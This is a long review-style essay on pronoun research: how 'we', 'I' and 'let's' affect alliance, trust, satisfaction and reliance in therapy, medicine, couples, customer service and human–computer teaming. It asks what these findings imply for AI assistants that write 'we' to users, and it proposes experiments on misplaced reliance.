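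### Therapists who say "we" more often

The most direct evidence on therapists' pronouns points in an unexpected direction. In *A natural language processing approach reveals first-person pronoun usage and non-fluency*, Ryu, Heisig and colleagues (2023) recorded 28 therapy sessions, each with a different patient, led by 18 therapists at two New York clinics. Most of the treatments were well under way, with a median of 14 or 15 sessions. Afterwards, patients and therapists privately filled in the short Working Alliance Inventory. The researchers transcribed the sessions and used LIWC to count each speaker's pronouns.

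"We" words, including "let's", made up about 1% of what therapists said and 0.5% of what patients said. Patients tended to rate the alliance lower when their therapist used these words more often, with a correlation of −0.45. The researchers had predicted that first-person pronouns would go with a weaker alliance, but they acknowledge that one might expect the opposite of an inclusive word like "we".

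The researchers also had the patients play a *trust game*. In each of ten rounds, an investor offered the patient part of a stake of 20 units. The patient received three times that amount and decided how much to send back. Patients earned a bigger bonus the more they kept. The investor was a computer program that imitated the therapist's general strategy, and the researchers told patients to play as if it were their therapist. Patients whose therapists said "we" more sent back a smaller share (a correlation of −0.38), and patients who rated the alliance higher sent back more (0.48).

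The researchers treat repayment as a sign of how trustworthy the patient finds the therapist, which is debatable because only the investor in this game risks anything by trusting the other player, since the money may not come back. Repayment looks closer to gratitude or fairness than to the belief that someone is dependable. It certainly isn't reliance, because no patient had to decide whether to follow advice.

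A *mediation test* then checked whether the figures fit a chain in which the therapist's pronouns lower repayment and lower repayment goes with a worse alliance. The estimated effect was just statistically significant for "I" (−1.84, 95% interval −4.37 to −0.03) and just short of significance for "we" (−3.05, 95% interval −7.50 to 0.01). This difference in significance means little, because both intervals end almost exactly at zero. Even if the figures fit the chain, the actual causal order may be different.

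The main result is also very imprecise, with only 28 sessions. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about −0.71 to −0.09 for the correlation with alliance, and from −0.66 to almost zero for the correlation with repayment. This calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, but eight of the therapists appear more than once.

The result for "we" came mainly from the 15 patients with a personality disorder (correlation −0.58), 12 of whom had borderline personality disorder. Unstable relationships are part of the borderline diagnosis, so these patients may well react to a therapist's "we" differently from most people. Therapists' use of "I" was also associated with a lower alliance (−0.45), but that result came mainly from the 13 patients without a personality disorder. Both findings might therefore reflect something about therapists who refer to themselves at all.

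Ryu and colleagues suggest that frequent "we" could reflect techniques for moving the strained relationships that patients were dealing with towards togetherness. If so, "we" is part of treating existing strain and does no harm. Two of their examples fit this explanation. In one, a therapist thanks the patient for being honest, says this matters for "our work", and adds "let's talk about that". That patient scored the alliance at 45, far below the average of 70. In the other, a therapist calmly explains what "we've been doing" in the sessions, and the patient's score was 75. But two examples are weak evidence, and the researchers did not analyse the context in which therapists said "we".

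Patients may instead have found "we" presumptuous because they didn't feel the partnership it implied, in which case the negative correlation might carry over to assistants. It shouldn't carry over if therapists said "we" to repair sessions that were going badly, because an assistant that writes "let's" in every reply isn't responding to a problem in the conversation.

### Sharing an experience without "we"

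Therapists can share a patient's experience without using a pronoun. *Distributing Agency and Experience in Therapeutic Interaction* (Etelämäki, Voutilainen and Weiste, 2021) studies this in Finnish using conversation analysis, in which researchers infer what each remark does from how the other person responds. Finnish has a *zero-person* form, in which the sentence has no subject and the verb could apply to "I", "you" or anyone. The paper draws on the linguist Laitinen, who describes this form as an empty place that anyone may enter.

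Researchers collected 74 moments from 70 recorded sessions in which a client complained about someone else, such as a parent. Therapists answered 51 of them with the zero-person, a sentence with no stated subject, and 23 with "you". In one session a client said she feared assault in the city at night, even with her boyfriend, Ville. The therapist replied in the zero-person, saying in effect that it is unsafe even with Ville. The client agreed and continued in the same form, as if the two were describing one experience. Of the 51 zero-person replies, 32 showed empathy like this. The other 19 invited the client to join in an interpretation, as when a therapist suggested that one "could turn" a thought around and look at it differently.

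Saying "you" marked the therapist and client as separate. After a client talked about a conflict of loyalty between divorced parents, the therapist began, "but on the other hand you also recognize", and brought up the mother's unpredictable temper. The client answered with the Finnish equivalent of "yeah yes but". The therapist was guessing at something only the client could know, and saying "you" made that clear. Etelämäki and colleagues don't treat this as a failure, because therapists need such guesses to find out what happened in a client's past.

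The study had only two therapists and four clients, and the researchers judged what was shared from the talk itself, without alliance scores. Still, it suggests that warmth is possible without a claim to partnership. An English-speaking assistant could write "That sounds frightening, even with him there" and show understanding without implying that it also walks home at night. It would have to be careful with "It isn't safe out there, even with him", which also makes a claim about the streets that a frightened user could easily take as confirmation of the danger.

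### Doctors who speak for a team

Doctors often use "we" for medical matters and "I" for sympathy. *Tailoring the delivery of cancer diagnosis to adolescent and young adult patients* (Korsvold, Lie and colleagues, 2016) analysed two consultations in Oslo in which an oncologist explained a cancer diagnosis to a distressed young patient. The paper cites earlier work by Skelton, Wearn and Hobbs, who found that "we" was more common than "I" in medical consultations, and that doctors used "we" for actions, such as recommending a treatment, and "I" with words about their own thoughts.

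The Oslo doctors did much the same. One told a high-school student with a large tumour that surgery would be easier "if we can shrink the tumor with chemotherapy". When the student objected that the tumour was growing, the doctor changed pronoun: "I realize that you think this takes too long, John." (The division wasn't perfect, since the same reply ended with "We understand.")

This "we" is mostly exclusive and means the medical team. When the student said he knew he was going to die, the doctor replied, "Our plan is *not* that you will die." The plan was the doctors' plan for him. A moment later the doctor said "we need you to be up for it", which again separated the team from the student, and he answered, "No, I'm in but". To the extent that he joined the plan, he did so by saying "I". A doctor who had started with an inclusive "our plan" might have skipped the question of whether he wanted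 to take part.

Korsvold and colleagues suggest that the team "we" may reassure patients that their doctor isn't deciding alone, but may also let the doctor keep a distance from personal involvement and responsibility. Both could be true of the same sentence. The study can't show which meaning the patients heard, because it interprets transcripts and doesn't report asking them. The researchers also picked these two consultations out of nine because the patients' emotions were so strong.

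The reassuring reading of "we" depends on a real team. A hospital's "we recommend chemotherapy first" implies that several specialists have reviewed the case, and they usually have. An assistant's use of the same sentence could give a user that impression when no one has reviewed the case. The evasive reading applies more easily to assistants, since "we'd suggest waiting" leaves it unclear who is giving the advice.

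### "We" to older patients

A carer might ask an older patient, "Are we ready for our bath?" Using "we" to mean "you" is a familiar feature of what people who study ageing call *elderspeak*. This style resembles talk to small children, with a raised pitch, short sentences and pet names like "dear".

The objection to a carer's "we" is that it's condescending. A yoga instructor who says "let's step forward" steps forward too, but a carer who says "let's have a bath" isn't getting in. The joint wording suggests that the patient can't manage alone or needs coaxing, and it makes refusal awkward because "no" sounds like letting a companion down. A parent has some excuse for saying "we" on behalf of a toddler who can't yet speak for itself, but an eighty-year-old usually can.

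It would be hard to show that the pronoun causes the harm. Someone who resents elderspeak may be reacting to the speaker's pitch, to being called "dear" or to needing help with a bath, and these tend to occur together. Written replies have no pitch, but an assistant can still use the same words, such as "Have we taken our pills today?" A customer of thirty might take that as a joke, but an older customer, who may have heard it repeatedly from nurses, has more reason to take it as a judgment of their competence.

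### Couples who say "we"

In couples, the use of "we" is mostly linked to better wellbeing. *Communal Coping in Couples With Health Problems* (Rentscher, 2019) reviews research on partners who treat an illness as "our" problem and deal with it together. Several studies used the share of "we" words in recorded talk as a sign of this attitude.

| Couples | Patient's problem | What went with more "we" |
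|---|---|---|
| 60 | Heart failure | From the spouse: better symptoms and general health over the next six months |
| 75 | Breast cancer | From the spouse: a better marriage and fewer depressive symptoms in the patient |
| 70 | Diabetes | From the spouse: less distress and better self-care in the patient |
| 20 | Smoking despite heart or lung disease | From the spouse before treatment, and from increases in both partners: success in quitting a year after treatment |
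| 188 | Alcohol use disorder | From the patient in the first session: more abstinent days later in treatment. From the spouse: more abstinent days six months after it |
| 33 | Alcohol use disorder | From the spouse during treatment: better results |

In several of these studies, the spouse's "we" predicted the patient's health better than the patient's own did. But in the heart-failure study, neither partner's pronouns were related to the patient's health at the start, and answers to a questionnaire about seeing the illness as shared didn't predict the illness's course. In the diabetes study, saying "we" was unrelated to how much partners said they had coped together.

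The patient often wasn't the person being addressed in these studies, so they don't show that sick people do better when someone says "we" to them. In the diabetes study, researchers interviewed the partners separately, so when a husband said "we changed how we eat", his wife was not in the room. That "we" is grammatically exclusive because it leaves out the interviewer, though it expresses a partnership with the patient. It is evidence of how the husband thinks about the illness, and probably of what he does about it, since he has probably helped change the couple's meals. An assistant that writes "we'll cut down on salt" makes no such change itself.

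One study in the review, however, found that couples were more likely to fall into a cycle in which one partner presses and the other withdraws when the spouse used more "we" relative to "I" than the patient did. This is only one result, from marriages, but many conversations with assistants also contain a lopsided "we", as when a user writes "my landlord" and "my deposit" and the assistant replies "let's get our money back".

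### Why the correlations point in different directions

The negative correlation in therapy is compatible with the positive ones in couples. The speakers meant different pairs of people by "we", and the researchers compared its use with different measures. The therapy research used a rating given after one session, while several of the couples studies used health months later. A therapist may also say "we" to fix a problem, while a spouse may say it because the marriage is already good.

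A speaker's reasons for saying "we" can be enough to make the word correlate with a weaker alliance even when it strengthens the alliance. In a hypothetical set of 100 therapy sessions, half are strained and half are smooth. Without frequent "we", patients would rate the alliance at 60 in a strained session and 75 in a smooth one. If frequent "we" adds 3 points in either kind of session, but therapists use it mostly in strained ones, the sessions with frequent "we" can still have a lower average rating than the rest.

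| | Strained sessions | Smooth sessions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent "we" | 40 sessions, rated 63 | 10 sessions, rated 78 | 66 |
| Little "we" | 10 sessions, rated 60 | 40 sessions, rated 75 | 72 |

Sessions with frequent "we" score 6 points worse, even though the word improved every one of them. A researcher who counted pronouns without knowing which sessions were strained would conclude that therapists should stop saying "we". Studies of couples could lead to the opposite mistake. If happy partners say "we" more and also look after each other better, "we" will predict good health even if the word itself has no effect on it.

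The heart-failure study followed people over time and found that the spouse's "we" came before the improvement, so the improvement can't have caused it. A good marriage could still have caused both. Rentscher also describes therapy sessions with 56 couples. After therapists used techniques meant to make the couples see a health problem as shared, both partners said "we" more and "I" less. This shows that a therapist can change how couples talk, but the techniques may have changed much more than the pronoun, including how well the partners worked together.

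Ryu and colleagues suggest settling the matter with trials that expose people to language with or without a given feature. Researchers can vary a word far more easily than an alliance. No ethics board would let them assign patients to a therapist the patients distrust, but a therapist could say "let's look at the diary" to half of the patients and "please look at the diary" to the rest.

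## Experiments on pronouns between people

When experimenters randomly choose who hears "we", the word can't be a sign that the conversation was already going badly. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run such experiments with single words on a screen, descriptions of relationships, and emails from shops. Any speakers were people or companies, so the results apply to AI assistants only by analogy.

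### "We" next to a nonsense word

The simplest of these experiments had no speaker. Perdue, Dovidio and colleagues (1990), in *Us and Them*, showed 23 students pairs of letter strings, such as "we" and "xeh", and asked them to press a key to show which was a real word. For half the students, "xeh" always appeared with "us", "we" or "ours", and "yof" always with "them", "they" or "theirs", 20 times each. For the other half, the two syllables were switched. Four more syllables appeared with other pronouns, such as "he", "you" and "mine". The students then rated how pleasant each syllable was.

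The researchers rescaled each student's six ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The syllable that had appeared with "we" words scored 0.68, the one with "they" words scored −0.35, and the other four averaged −0.08. Students found a syllable more pleasant than the others when it was paired with "we", but not significantly less pleasant when it was paired with "they". None of them had noticed the pattern. The average gap between the "we" and "they" syllables was about 0.9 times the gap's standard deviation across students. This is a large effect, but the estimate is rough because there were only 23 students.

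Two further experiments measured reaction times. Thirty students judged whether words like "helpful" and "sloppy" were good or bad traits, just after a pronoun had flashed up for 55 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice it. They recognised good traits in 1,020 milliseconds after a "we" word and in 1,108 after a "they" word. Another 32 students decided whether a trait could ever describe a person, and some trials began with a meaningless "xxx" instead of a pronoun. The students responded to good traits in 747 milliseconds after "we", 810 after "they" and 804 after "xxx", so "they" had about the same effect on good traits as "xxx".

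"We" might be pleasant only because it includes "me". Syllables that appeared with "me" and "mine" scored just 0.29, which counts against this, but the difference from 0.68 wasn't statistically significant. Perdue and colleagues also point out that other pleasant words, such as "good", might have the same effect. Later experiments again found that "we" words made syllables seem more pleasant, and also more familiar.

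An assistant's replies repeatedly pair "our" with the user's plan. Someone who reads "our budget" and "our opening" twenty times might come to like the idea of opening a café slightly more. The user's own feelings about the café would change without any belief about what the assistant thinks of it, so this effect would differ from perceived endorsement. It would probably be small, since people have no feelings about "xeh" beforehand and plenty about a business they have dreamed of for years. The result for familiarity is potentially more worrying because people tend to take familiar statements for true, though finding a syllable familiar is very different from believing a sentence.

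### "We" instead of "she and I"

"We went to the lake" and "she and I went to the lake" can describe the same trip. Fitzsimons and Kay (2004), in *Language and interpersonal cognition*, tested whether people hear a difference. In their first study, participants who read about a relationship described with "we" thought it was closer and of higher quality than those who read "she and I". Changing the pronoun had similar effects on how participants saw their own ongoing relationships and an actual interaction. Earlier research had found only that close couples say "we" more. These studies show that the word can also make a relationship seem closer.

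In the first study, "we" referred to the narrator and another person, not the reader, so the result shows what an outsider infers about two other people. The studies of participants' own relationships and of a real interaction are closer to the situation of someone whom an assistant includes in "we".

The comparison with "she and I" is also a problem because people who are close rarely call themselves that, so the phrase may sound as if the speaker is avoiding "we". The difference could come as much from "she and I" sounding cold as from "we" sounding warm. An assistant that doesn't write "let's check our figures" would write "here are the figures" or "check your figures", and hardly ever "you and I should check the figures". An experiment on assistants should therefore compare "we" with the phrases they would actually use.

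Companies also use an inclusive "we" with their customers. Sela, Wheeler and Sarial-Abi (2012), in *We Are Not the Same as You and I*, ran four experiments on marketing messages that said either "we" or "you and" the brand. The closer "we" sometimes improved people's attitudes to real brands and sometimes made them worse. Wheeler explains that when brands act in ways people don't expect, "that raises a red flag" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2012). What people expect depends on the industry. Wheeler thinks "we" can work for everyone when readers aren't paying much attention, but that when customers are thinking carefully, a company has to know what relationship they expect.

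This experiment is probably the closest to the case of an assistant, because a company that says "we" to a customer also claims a closeness it may not have earned. If the result carries over, the same "let's" could please a user who treats the assistant as a companion and irritate one who treats it as a tool. It should also put users off most when they read closely, as they might when asking about a drug or a contract. A researcher could test this by asking users what they expect from an assistant before showing them a reply with or without "let's".

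### When "I" works better than the company's "we"

In customer service, companies mostly use the exclusive "we", and they seem to be wrong about how well it works. In *(I'm) Happy to Help (You)*, Packard, Moore and McFerran (2018) first had customer service managers and agents read a customer's email and choose between a reply beginning "We are happy to help" and one beginning "I am happy to help". About 92% of the 67 managers and 88% of the 179 agents chose "we". In a separate survey of 498 people, the 154 who had never managed anyone or worked in customer service also thought that employees should talk more about what "we" can do (5.84 out of 7) than about what "I" can do (5.10).

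To see which pronouns companies use, the researchers sent made-up customer emails to 40 of the 100 largest online retailers. Every reply contained at least one "we", and fewer than half contained an "I". "We" words made up 4.83% of the text, about six times their share in a large sample of ordinary English. "I" words made up 0.94%, about a sixth of their usual share. Independent judges found that every "we" in these replies left out the customer.

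The researchers then took six of the real replies and changed "we" to "I" wherever this kept the meaning. They left "We do not offer international shipping" unchanged because a single employee doesn't set that policy. Students imagined being the customer and rated their satisfaction with the agent and their intention to buy from the company. Other experiments used an email about a late parcel and a conversation with a salesperson about jeans. All ratings were out of 7. The last column converts the published test statistics into standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the usual spread between people.

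| Situation | Participants | "We" | "I" | Advantage of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six real replies: satisfaction | 211 Canadian students | 4.48 | 5.32 | 0.6 |
| Six real replies: intention to buy | The same students | 4.40 | 5.07 | 0.5 |
| Late parcel | 159 Americans online | 4.01 | 5.19 | 1.0 |
| Jeans, nothing known about the salesperson's care | 159 Canadian students (half of them in this row) | 5.57 | 6.04 | 0.5 |
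| Jeans, salesperson known to be caring and helpful | The other half | 6.09 | 5.96 | −0.1 |

These are large effects for a change of one or two words. In *Are You Speaking to Your Customers the Right Way?*, a later version for managers, Packard, Moore and McFerran say that "I" did significantly better "in all cases". That is true of satisfaction, but the difference in intention to buy was statistically significant for only four of the six companies.

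The late-parcel experiment also tested a version with neither pronoun ("The order is leaving the warehouse"), which scored 4.38. "We" scored slightly lower, but the difference wasn't significant. So "I" helped, but it isn't clear that "we" did any harm.

Packard and colleagues think "I" works because it suggests that the agent cares about the customer (empathy) and is personally acting for them (agency). In the late-parcel experiment, participants who read "I" rated the agent higher on both, and a mediation test was consistent with these ratings leading to the higher satisfaction. The jeans experiment is better evidence because it changed the supposed cause directly. When participants already knew that the salesperson understood their tastes and went out of her way to help, the pronoun no longer made a difference. The researchers found the same pattern with 413 Americans, even when they told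 participants only that the salesperson cared, or only that she took the initiative.

If this carries over to assistants, pronouns should matter most in a first conversation, when the user has little other evidence about the assistant. Someone who has used an assistant daily for a year already has a view of how helpful it is.

### What customers went on to buy

People can say they would shop somewhere again and then not do it, so the researchers also looked at real purchases. A multinational online retailer gave them customer service emails from 2004, and they could link 1,277 exchanges to customers' accounts. They used LIWC to count the pronouns in each agent's first reply, then checked how much the customer spent over the next 90 days. They adjusted for the customer's spending in the previous 90 days and use of the same pronouns.

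Customers spent more when the agent had used "I" more, but the agent's use of "we" had no clear relationship with spending. A 10% increase in "I" words, from about 18 to 20 per thousand words, was associated with 0.8% more purchases. The link was still there after 180 days but not after a year.

The retailer didn't assign pronouns at random, so something else about the emails may explain the link between "I" and spending. Agents adapted their replies from standard text that managers had written, and an "I" may just be a sign that an agent put effort into the reply. The researchers checked this only indirectly. They found that the link was no different in longer exchanges, where they expected standard text to be rarer.

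Concrete detail is another possible explanation. Yin, Wakslak and Joshi, in *"I" Am More Concrete Than "We"*, found across three archival data sets and two experiments that speakers who use more concrete language also say "I" more, relative to "we". "I found your parcel at the Leeds depot" is more useful than "we value your custom", and would be with either pronoun. Packard and colleagues adjusted for the topic, the customer's emotional tone and whether the email was a complaint, among other things, but not for how concrete the reply was. Their estimate that companies could raise revenue by up to 7% by retraining staff assumes that the pronoun caused the spending, so it looks optimistic. The laboratory experiments are stronger evidence about the effect of the pronoun itself.

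### Why the two results don't conflict

"We" did better than the alternative in the closeness studies and worse in the customer service studies. People may prefer a speaker who seems closer to them, which would explain both results. When an agent writes "we're looking into your refund", "we" means the agent and the company, not the customer. Switching to "I" leaves out the company, so the customer is dealing with one person. An inclusive "we" would group the agent with the customer.

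Packard and colleagues suggest that "we" might help if it meant the agent and the customer, but they didn't test this. So their research gives no reason for an assistant to avoid "let's look at your refund". It does give some reason to prefer "I'm looking into your refund" to "we're looking into your refund", although "I" may not work as well for software. When a human agent says "I", the customer knows that a particular person has taken on the problem, which isn't true when an assistant says it. In the tourist-information study, where "I" could only mean the chatbot, participants preferred "we".

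Their experiments on "you" are also relevant to "let's". In one, 451 Americans read a reply about returning a faulty product. "If you have your username, you can look into the account" scored 4.41, while "If your username is available, your account can be looked into" scored 4.88. The researchers attribute the difference to grammar, because the first version makes the customer the one who acts. But it also gives the customer a job, which someone who has just received a faulty product may not want. "Let's look into the account" doesn't specify who will do this, so a customer may hear it as an offer of help and then be annoyed to find that the next step is theirs. An experiment on "let's" would have to keep the division of work the same in every version to isolate the effect of the wording.

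### "We" and the threat from AI

*First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, connects using "we" rather than "I" with seeing AI as more of a threat, and proposes a "scope-expansion" explanation. Yin and colleagues likewise connect abstract language and the use of "we" with communicative scope, roughly the range of people and situations a message has to cover. The idea is presumably that people who think about AI as "we" have a whole society in mind rather than just their own job and phone, so they see much more to lose.

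The "we" here refers to people, not to a user and an assistant, so the finding doesn't show that users distrust an assistant that says "we". It does make the result with "xeh" look less general, because if "we" simply made whatever was nearby seem more pleasant, thinking about AI as "we" should make AI seem nicer. Apparently, who the word brings to mind also matters. If a user asks about automation, the reply "we all need to prepare for this" might worry them more than "you may want to prepare for this", even though it sounds friendlier.

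### Liking a message and believing it

The experiments are good evidence that pronouns can change how pleasant a word seems, how close a relationship looks and how satisfied a customer feels. They didn't test whether pronouns make people more likely to accept something false. For example, the reply about the late parcel promised delivery in three to five days, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether they believed it.

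Participants rated whether the agent "acts on my behalf", and people who believe this of someone may well check that person's work less. But a customer can be sure the agent means well and still suspect that he has looked up the wrong parcel. Closeness could also make people more willing to object, since it is easier to tell a friend than a stranger that they've made a mistake. And if an unexpected "we" makes readers suspicious, as Wheeler says, careful readers might check more.

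A small change to the customer service experiments would help settle this. Suppose a customer asks whether they can still return a lamp after 40 days, and the shop's returns page, one click away, gives a limit of 30. Some participants read the correct limit in the reply, and others read that it is 60 days. For half of each group, the reply begins "Let's look at the returns rule", and for the other half it begins "Here is the returns rule". The researcher records who opens the page and who decides to send the lamp back. If "let's" makes people follow the wrong answer more often, it has increased their reliance on the reply when that reliance is harmful, and the clicks would show whether this happened because they checked less.

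The experiment would need more participants than most of the experiments described here. If 50% of participants follow the wrong answer without "let's" and 60% follow it with "let's", a researcher needs about 390 people per wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the wrong answer alone would therefore take nearly 800 people, while the largest experiments by Packard and colleagues had 451.

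## Experiments in which a machine speaks as a teammate

The phrase "our plan" can suggest that the user and assistant are on the same team and that they will succeed or fail together. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) tested these two ideas separately, long before chatbots could hold a real conversation. Students followed a computer's advice more closely when they expected to receive the same result as the computer, but sharing only a team name with it had no detectable effect.

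### A shared result and a shared name

The 56 students first ranked 12 objects, such as a flashlight and a compass, by how much they would help someone survive in a desert. They then exchanged views with a computer about each object and ranked the objects again.

Before the exchange, the experimenters told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" and would work with a teammate called the "blue computer". They told the others that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". The experimenters also told half of the students in each group that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

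The computer showed every student the same comments, but it made its ranking by rearranging the student's own list. An object the student had put second, for example, always came fifth on the computer's list. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and the researchers measured conformity by how close the student's second ranking came to the computer's.

The table converts the published test statistics into standard deviations. The figures for the team name show the size of the difference but not its direction.

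| Outcome | Shared evaluation | Shared team name |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling part of a team with the computer | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Feeling similar to the computer | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Seeing oneself as cooperative | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Openness to the computer's influence | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Rated quality of the computer's information | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Rated friendliness of that information | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Conformity to the computer's ranking | 0.9 | 0.1 |

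All the effects of the shared evaluation were statistically significant, and none of the effects of the name were. But the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of the name, because with 28 students on each side, the 95% interval for its effect on conformity reaches about 0.7 standard deviations. Nass and colleagues are too confident when they argue from the low test statistics for the name that the sample was large enough to detect an effect.

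Conforming had no obvious benefit for the students, because the computer's list only rearranged their own and there is no reason to think it was better. Students who expected a single evaluation may also have reasonably guessed that the two lists ought to match, which would explain some of the conformity. But it wouldn't explain why they also rated the same comments as more helpful and insightful.

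If "we" in an assistant's reply works like the name "blue team", it should have little effect by itself. The assistant loses nothing if the user's café fails, and a user who remembers this may treat "our plan" as a figure of speech. But the experimenters changed only what students believed about the evaluation, so a sentence that leads users to believe they share a result with the assistant might have an effect even though they don't share one. "We can't afford to get this wrong" suggests a shared result more strongly than "let's look at the figures".

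Nass and colleagues suggest that a team name might matter only when people can take it as a sign of a shared result. Half of the students with the team name had just heard that only their own work would count. Users of an assistant seldom hear anything so explicit, so "we" might mislead them more easily than "blue team" misled the students.

### Colours, uniforms and companions

Xu and Lombard (2017), in *Persuasive computing*, found the opposite pattern. In their study, 72 students each chose a colour to represent themselves, then joined a text discussion with three computer programs. For half of the students the programs took the same colour, and for the other half each program took a different one. The researchers again told some students that everyone in the group would get the same score.

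Students whose colour matched felt closer to the programs, scoring 4.68 out of 7 on statements like "I have a lot in common with the computer programs", compared with 3.98 for the other students. The shared score made no significant difference (4.29 with it, 4.40 without).

The timing of the questions may explain the disagreement. Xu and Lombard asked about closeness before the discussion began, when the students knew little about the programs except their colours. Nass and colleagues asked after the students had worked through all 12 objects with the computer. A label might affect first impressions and then lose its influence, while a shared result might matter only after the student and computer have done some work together. Neither experiment tested this, and with samples this small, one of the two patterns could be due to chance.

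The programs then argued against each student's answers to three dilemmas. Students who had felt closer to the programs rated them as more trustworthy and changed their answers more. But the experimenters did not directly control how close the students felt. Someone who likes computers might feel close to the programs and also be easy for them to persuade. The experimenters adjusted for attitudes to computers, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

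*Trusting Robots in Teams*, by You and Robert, also found that a team name did little to increase trust in robots. Pairs of people used remote-controlled Lego robots to carry water bottles along a course. Some pairs chose a team name, wore matching university basketball jerseys, and dressed the robots in baby clothes with the same university's name. Some pairs also built their robots first.

| | Trust in the robots (out of 5) | Trust in the human partner (out of 5) |
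|---|---|---|
| With team name and uniforms | 2.68 | 3.98 |
| Without them | 2.49 | 3.61 |
| Built the robots | 2.76 | 3.81 |
| Did not build them | 2.42 | 3.79 |

The team name and uniforms raised people's trust in their human partner, but their trust in the robots didn't rise significantly. Building a robot raised trust in the robots but not in the partner. Trust in the robots was highest in pairs that had the name and uniforms and had also built a robot, so a team name may help once people have some other tie to the machine. But these robots were remote-controlled vehicles that gave no advice, and it is unclear how closely trust in them resembles trust in an assistant's answer about tax.

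A label alone sometimes changes how people respond to a machine. Xu and Lombard describe earlier research in which people expressed more support for a robot called NAO after hearing only that they were on its team. A newer set of studies, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), concerns labels for language models, such as "tool", "machine" and "companion". As its title indicates, the companion label changes what sort of mind people think the model has. That could make "we" more believable, since a companion can be a partner in a way that a tool can't, but finding "we" believable isn't the same as following the model's advice.

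### Assistants that use the user's own dialect

An assistant can also claim to belong to the user's group by the way it writes. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 users of Queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of someone's watch. For each question they could accept a suggestion from an assistant or work it out themselves. One assistant wrote in standard American English and the other in the participant's own variety. (The suggestions were prewritten, so nobody talked to a live model.)

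Speakers of African American English accepted slightly more suggestions from the assistant that wrote in standard English, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. They also trusted it more (0.19) and found it less frustrating (0.21). The researchers had expected people to rely more on the assistant that wrote like them. Users of Queer slang felt more as if they were dealing with someone when the assistant used their slang (0.23), but they didn't trust it more. They accepted slightly fewer of its suggestions (0.08), which the abstract reports as greater reliance on standard English, although the difference was not statistically significant.

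These figures come only from the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the dialect as the researchers intended. Participants' comments help explain them. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Another disliked the idea of an AI using African American English, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Several thought the dialect sounded like mockery.

This matters when "we" implies that the speaker belongs to a group, as in the "in English, we say" that made Urakova feel like a corrected pupil. A user may notice that claim and reject it. "Let's check the total" implies much less, because two parties can check a total without having anything else in common. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an assistant that writes "we women know how this feels" than about one that writes "let's".

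The study by Basoah and colleagues also shows that feelings and behaviour can be only loosely connected. People who were more satisfied with an assistant accepted more of its suggestions, but the correlations were only between 0.29 and 0.44, and the other attitudes measured had weaker links to behaviour. The slang made the assistant seem more present without making people depend on it more, a difference that measuring social presence alone would not have revealed.

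### Tutors that say "let's"

None of these experiments changed a machine's pronouns, but researchers studying teaching software came closer when they applied Brown and Levinson's account of politeness to computer tutors. In *Experimental Evaluation of Polite Interaction Tactics for Pedagogical Agents*, Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2005) started from the observation that human instructors often use politeness to support learners' confidence and interest. A polite tutor of this kind might say "Let's check the units" or "Do you want to check the units?" instead of "Check the units."

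In the early experiments, a person behind the scenes helped run the tutor, a method researchers call *Wizard of Oz*. Learners given polite feedback learned more than those given direct feedback. The benefit was larger for learners who had said they preferred indirect feedback.

The result didn't hold up well outside the laboratory. Students who used a polite web-based chemistry tutor in class or for homework learned only slightly more than students who used a direct one, and the difference wasn't significant. In *Polite web-based intelligent tutors*, McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer (2011) later asked when a tutor should be polite, comparing laboratories with classrooms and students who knew little of the subject with students who knew more.

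The effect of politeness may also wear off. In a foreign-language training program, researchers coded learners' facial expressions as they received feedback. As the learners got used to the tutor, they reacted less favourably to polite feedback and came to prefer direct feedback. This would fit with people coming to hear "let's" as a set phrase, though the learners may simply have become impatient. Someone who uses an assistant daily has far more time to get used to its politeness than a participant in a one-hour experiment.

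These results are hard to apply to "we" for two reasons. The polite versions combined "let's" with questions and suggestions, so nobody can say how much the pronoun contributed. The results also concern learning, and a student who learns more from a tutor may depend on it less, whereas the worry about assistants is that people will depend on them too much.

### A tourism chatbot's "we"

*Chatbots language design* concludes from a tourist-information experiment that people preferred a chatbot to use "we", in the exclusive sense of the visitor centre's staff, rather than "I". The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests, and the experiment may be a less direct test of pronouns than it first seems.

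Three human tourist assistants wrote the original answers. The researchers rewrote them in a different style, adding first-person pronouns and making many other changes. They showed 178 Americans pairs of answers, told them that a chatbot had produced both, and asked which had the more appropriate language, which was more credible, or which gave the better experience. The participants made about 4,700 choices and mostly preferred the originals.

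The analysis counted "I" and "we" as a single feature, so it can't show which one people liked. The researchers inferred a preference for "we" partly because "I" often appeared with "would", as in "I'd suggest", and people seemed to dislike words like "would". They also drew on remarks from 12 other people who did the task in a laboratory. One said that a chatbot's "I" sounded "too much like pandering". Another found "We have 50 miles of trails" more personable than "There are 50 miles of trails", which uses neither "I" nor "we".

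The statistics have a further problem. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the number of first-person pronouns in the rewritten answer from the number in the original, then used the difference to predict whether people would choose the rewritten answer. A positive weight on this difference should mean that people chose the rewritten answer more often when it had *fewer* of these pronouns. The researchers found a positive weight but interpreted it as a preference for *more* of them. Unless the paper misdescribes the calculation, first-person pronouns of both kinds may have put people off.

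The experiment gives little reason to think that "we" makes a chatbot more credible. A direct test would change "I" to "we" and keep the rest of the answer the same.

### "I" against "the system"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) varied almost nothing but the pronoun, though they tested "I" rather than "we". They had 2,165 American adults ask what looked like a language model 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Every answer began "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest, and the information that followed was identical. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a computer voice speak them.

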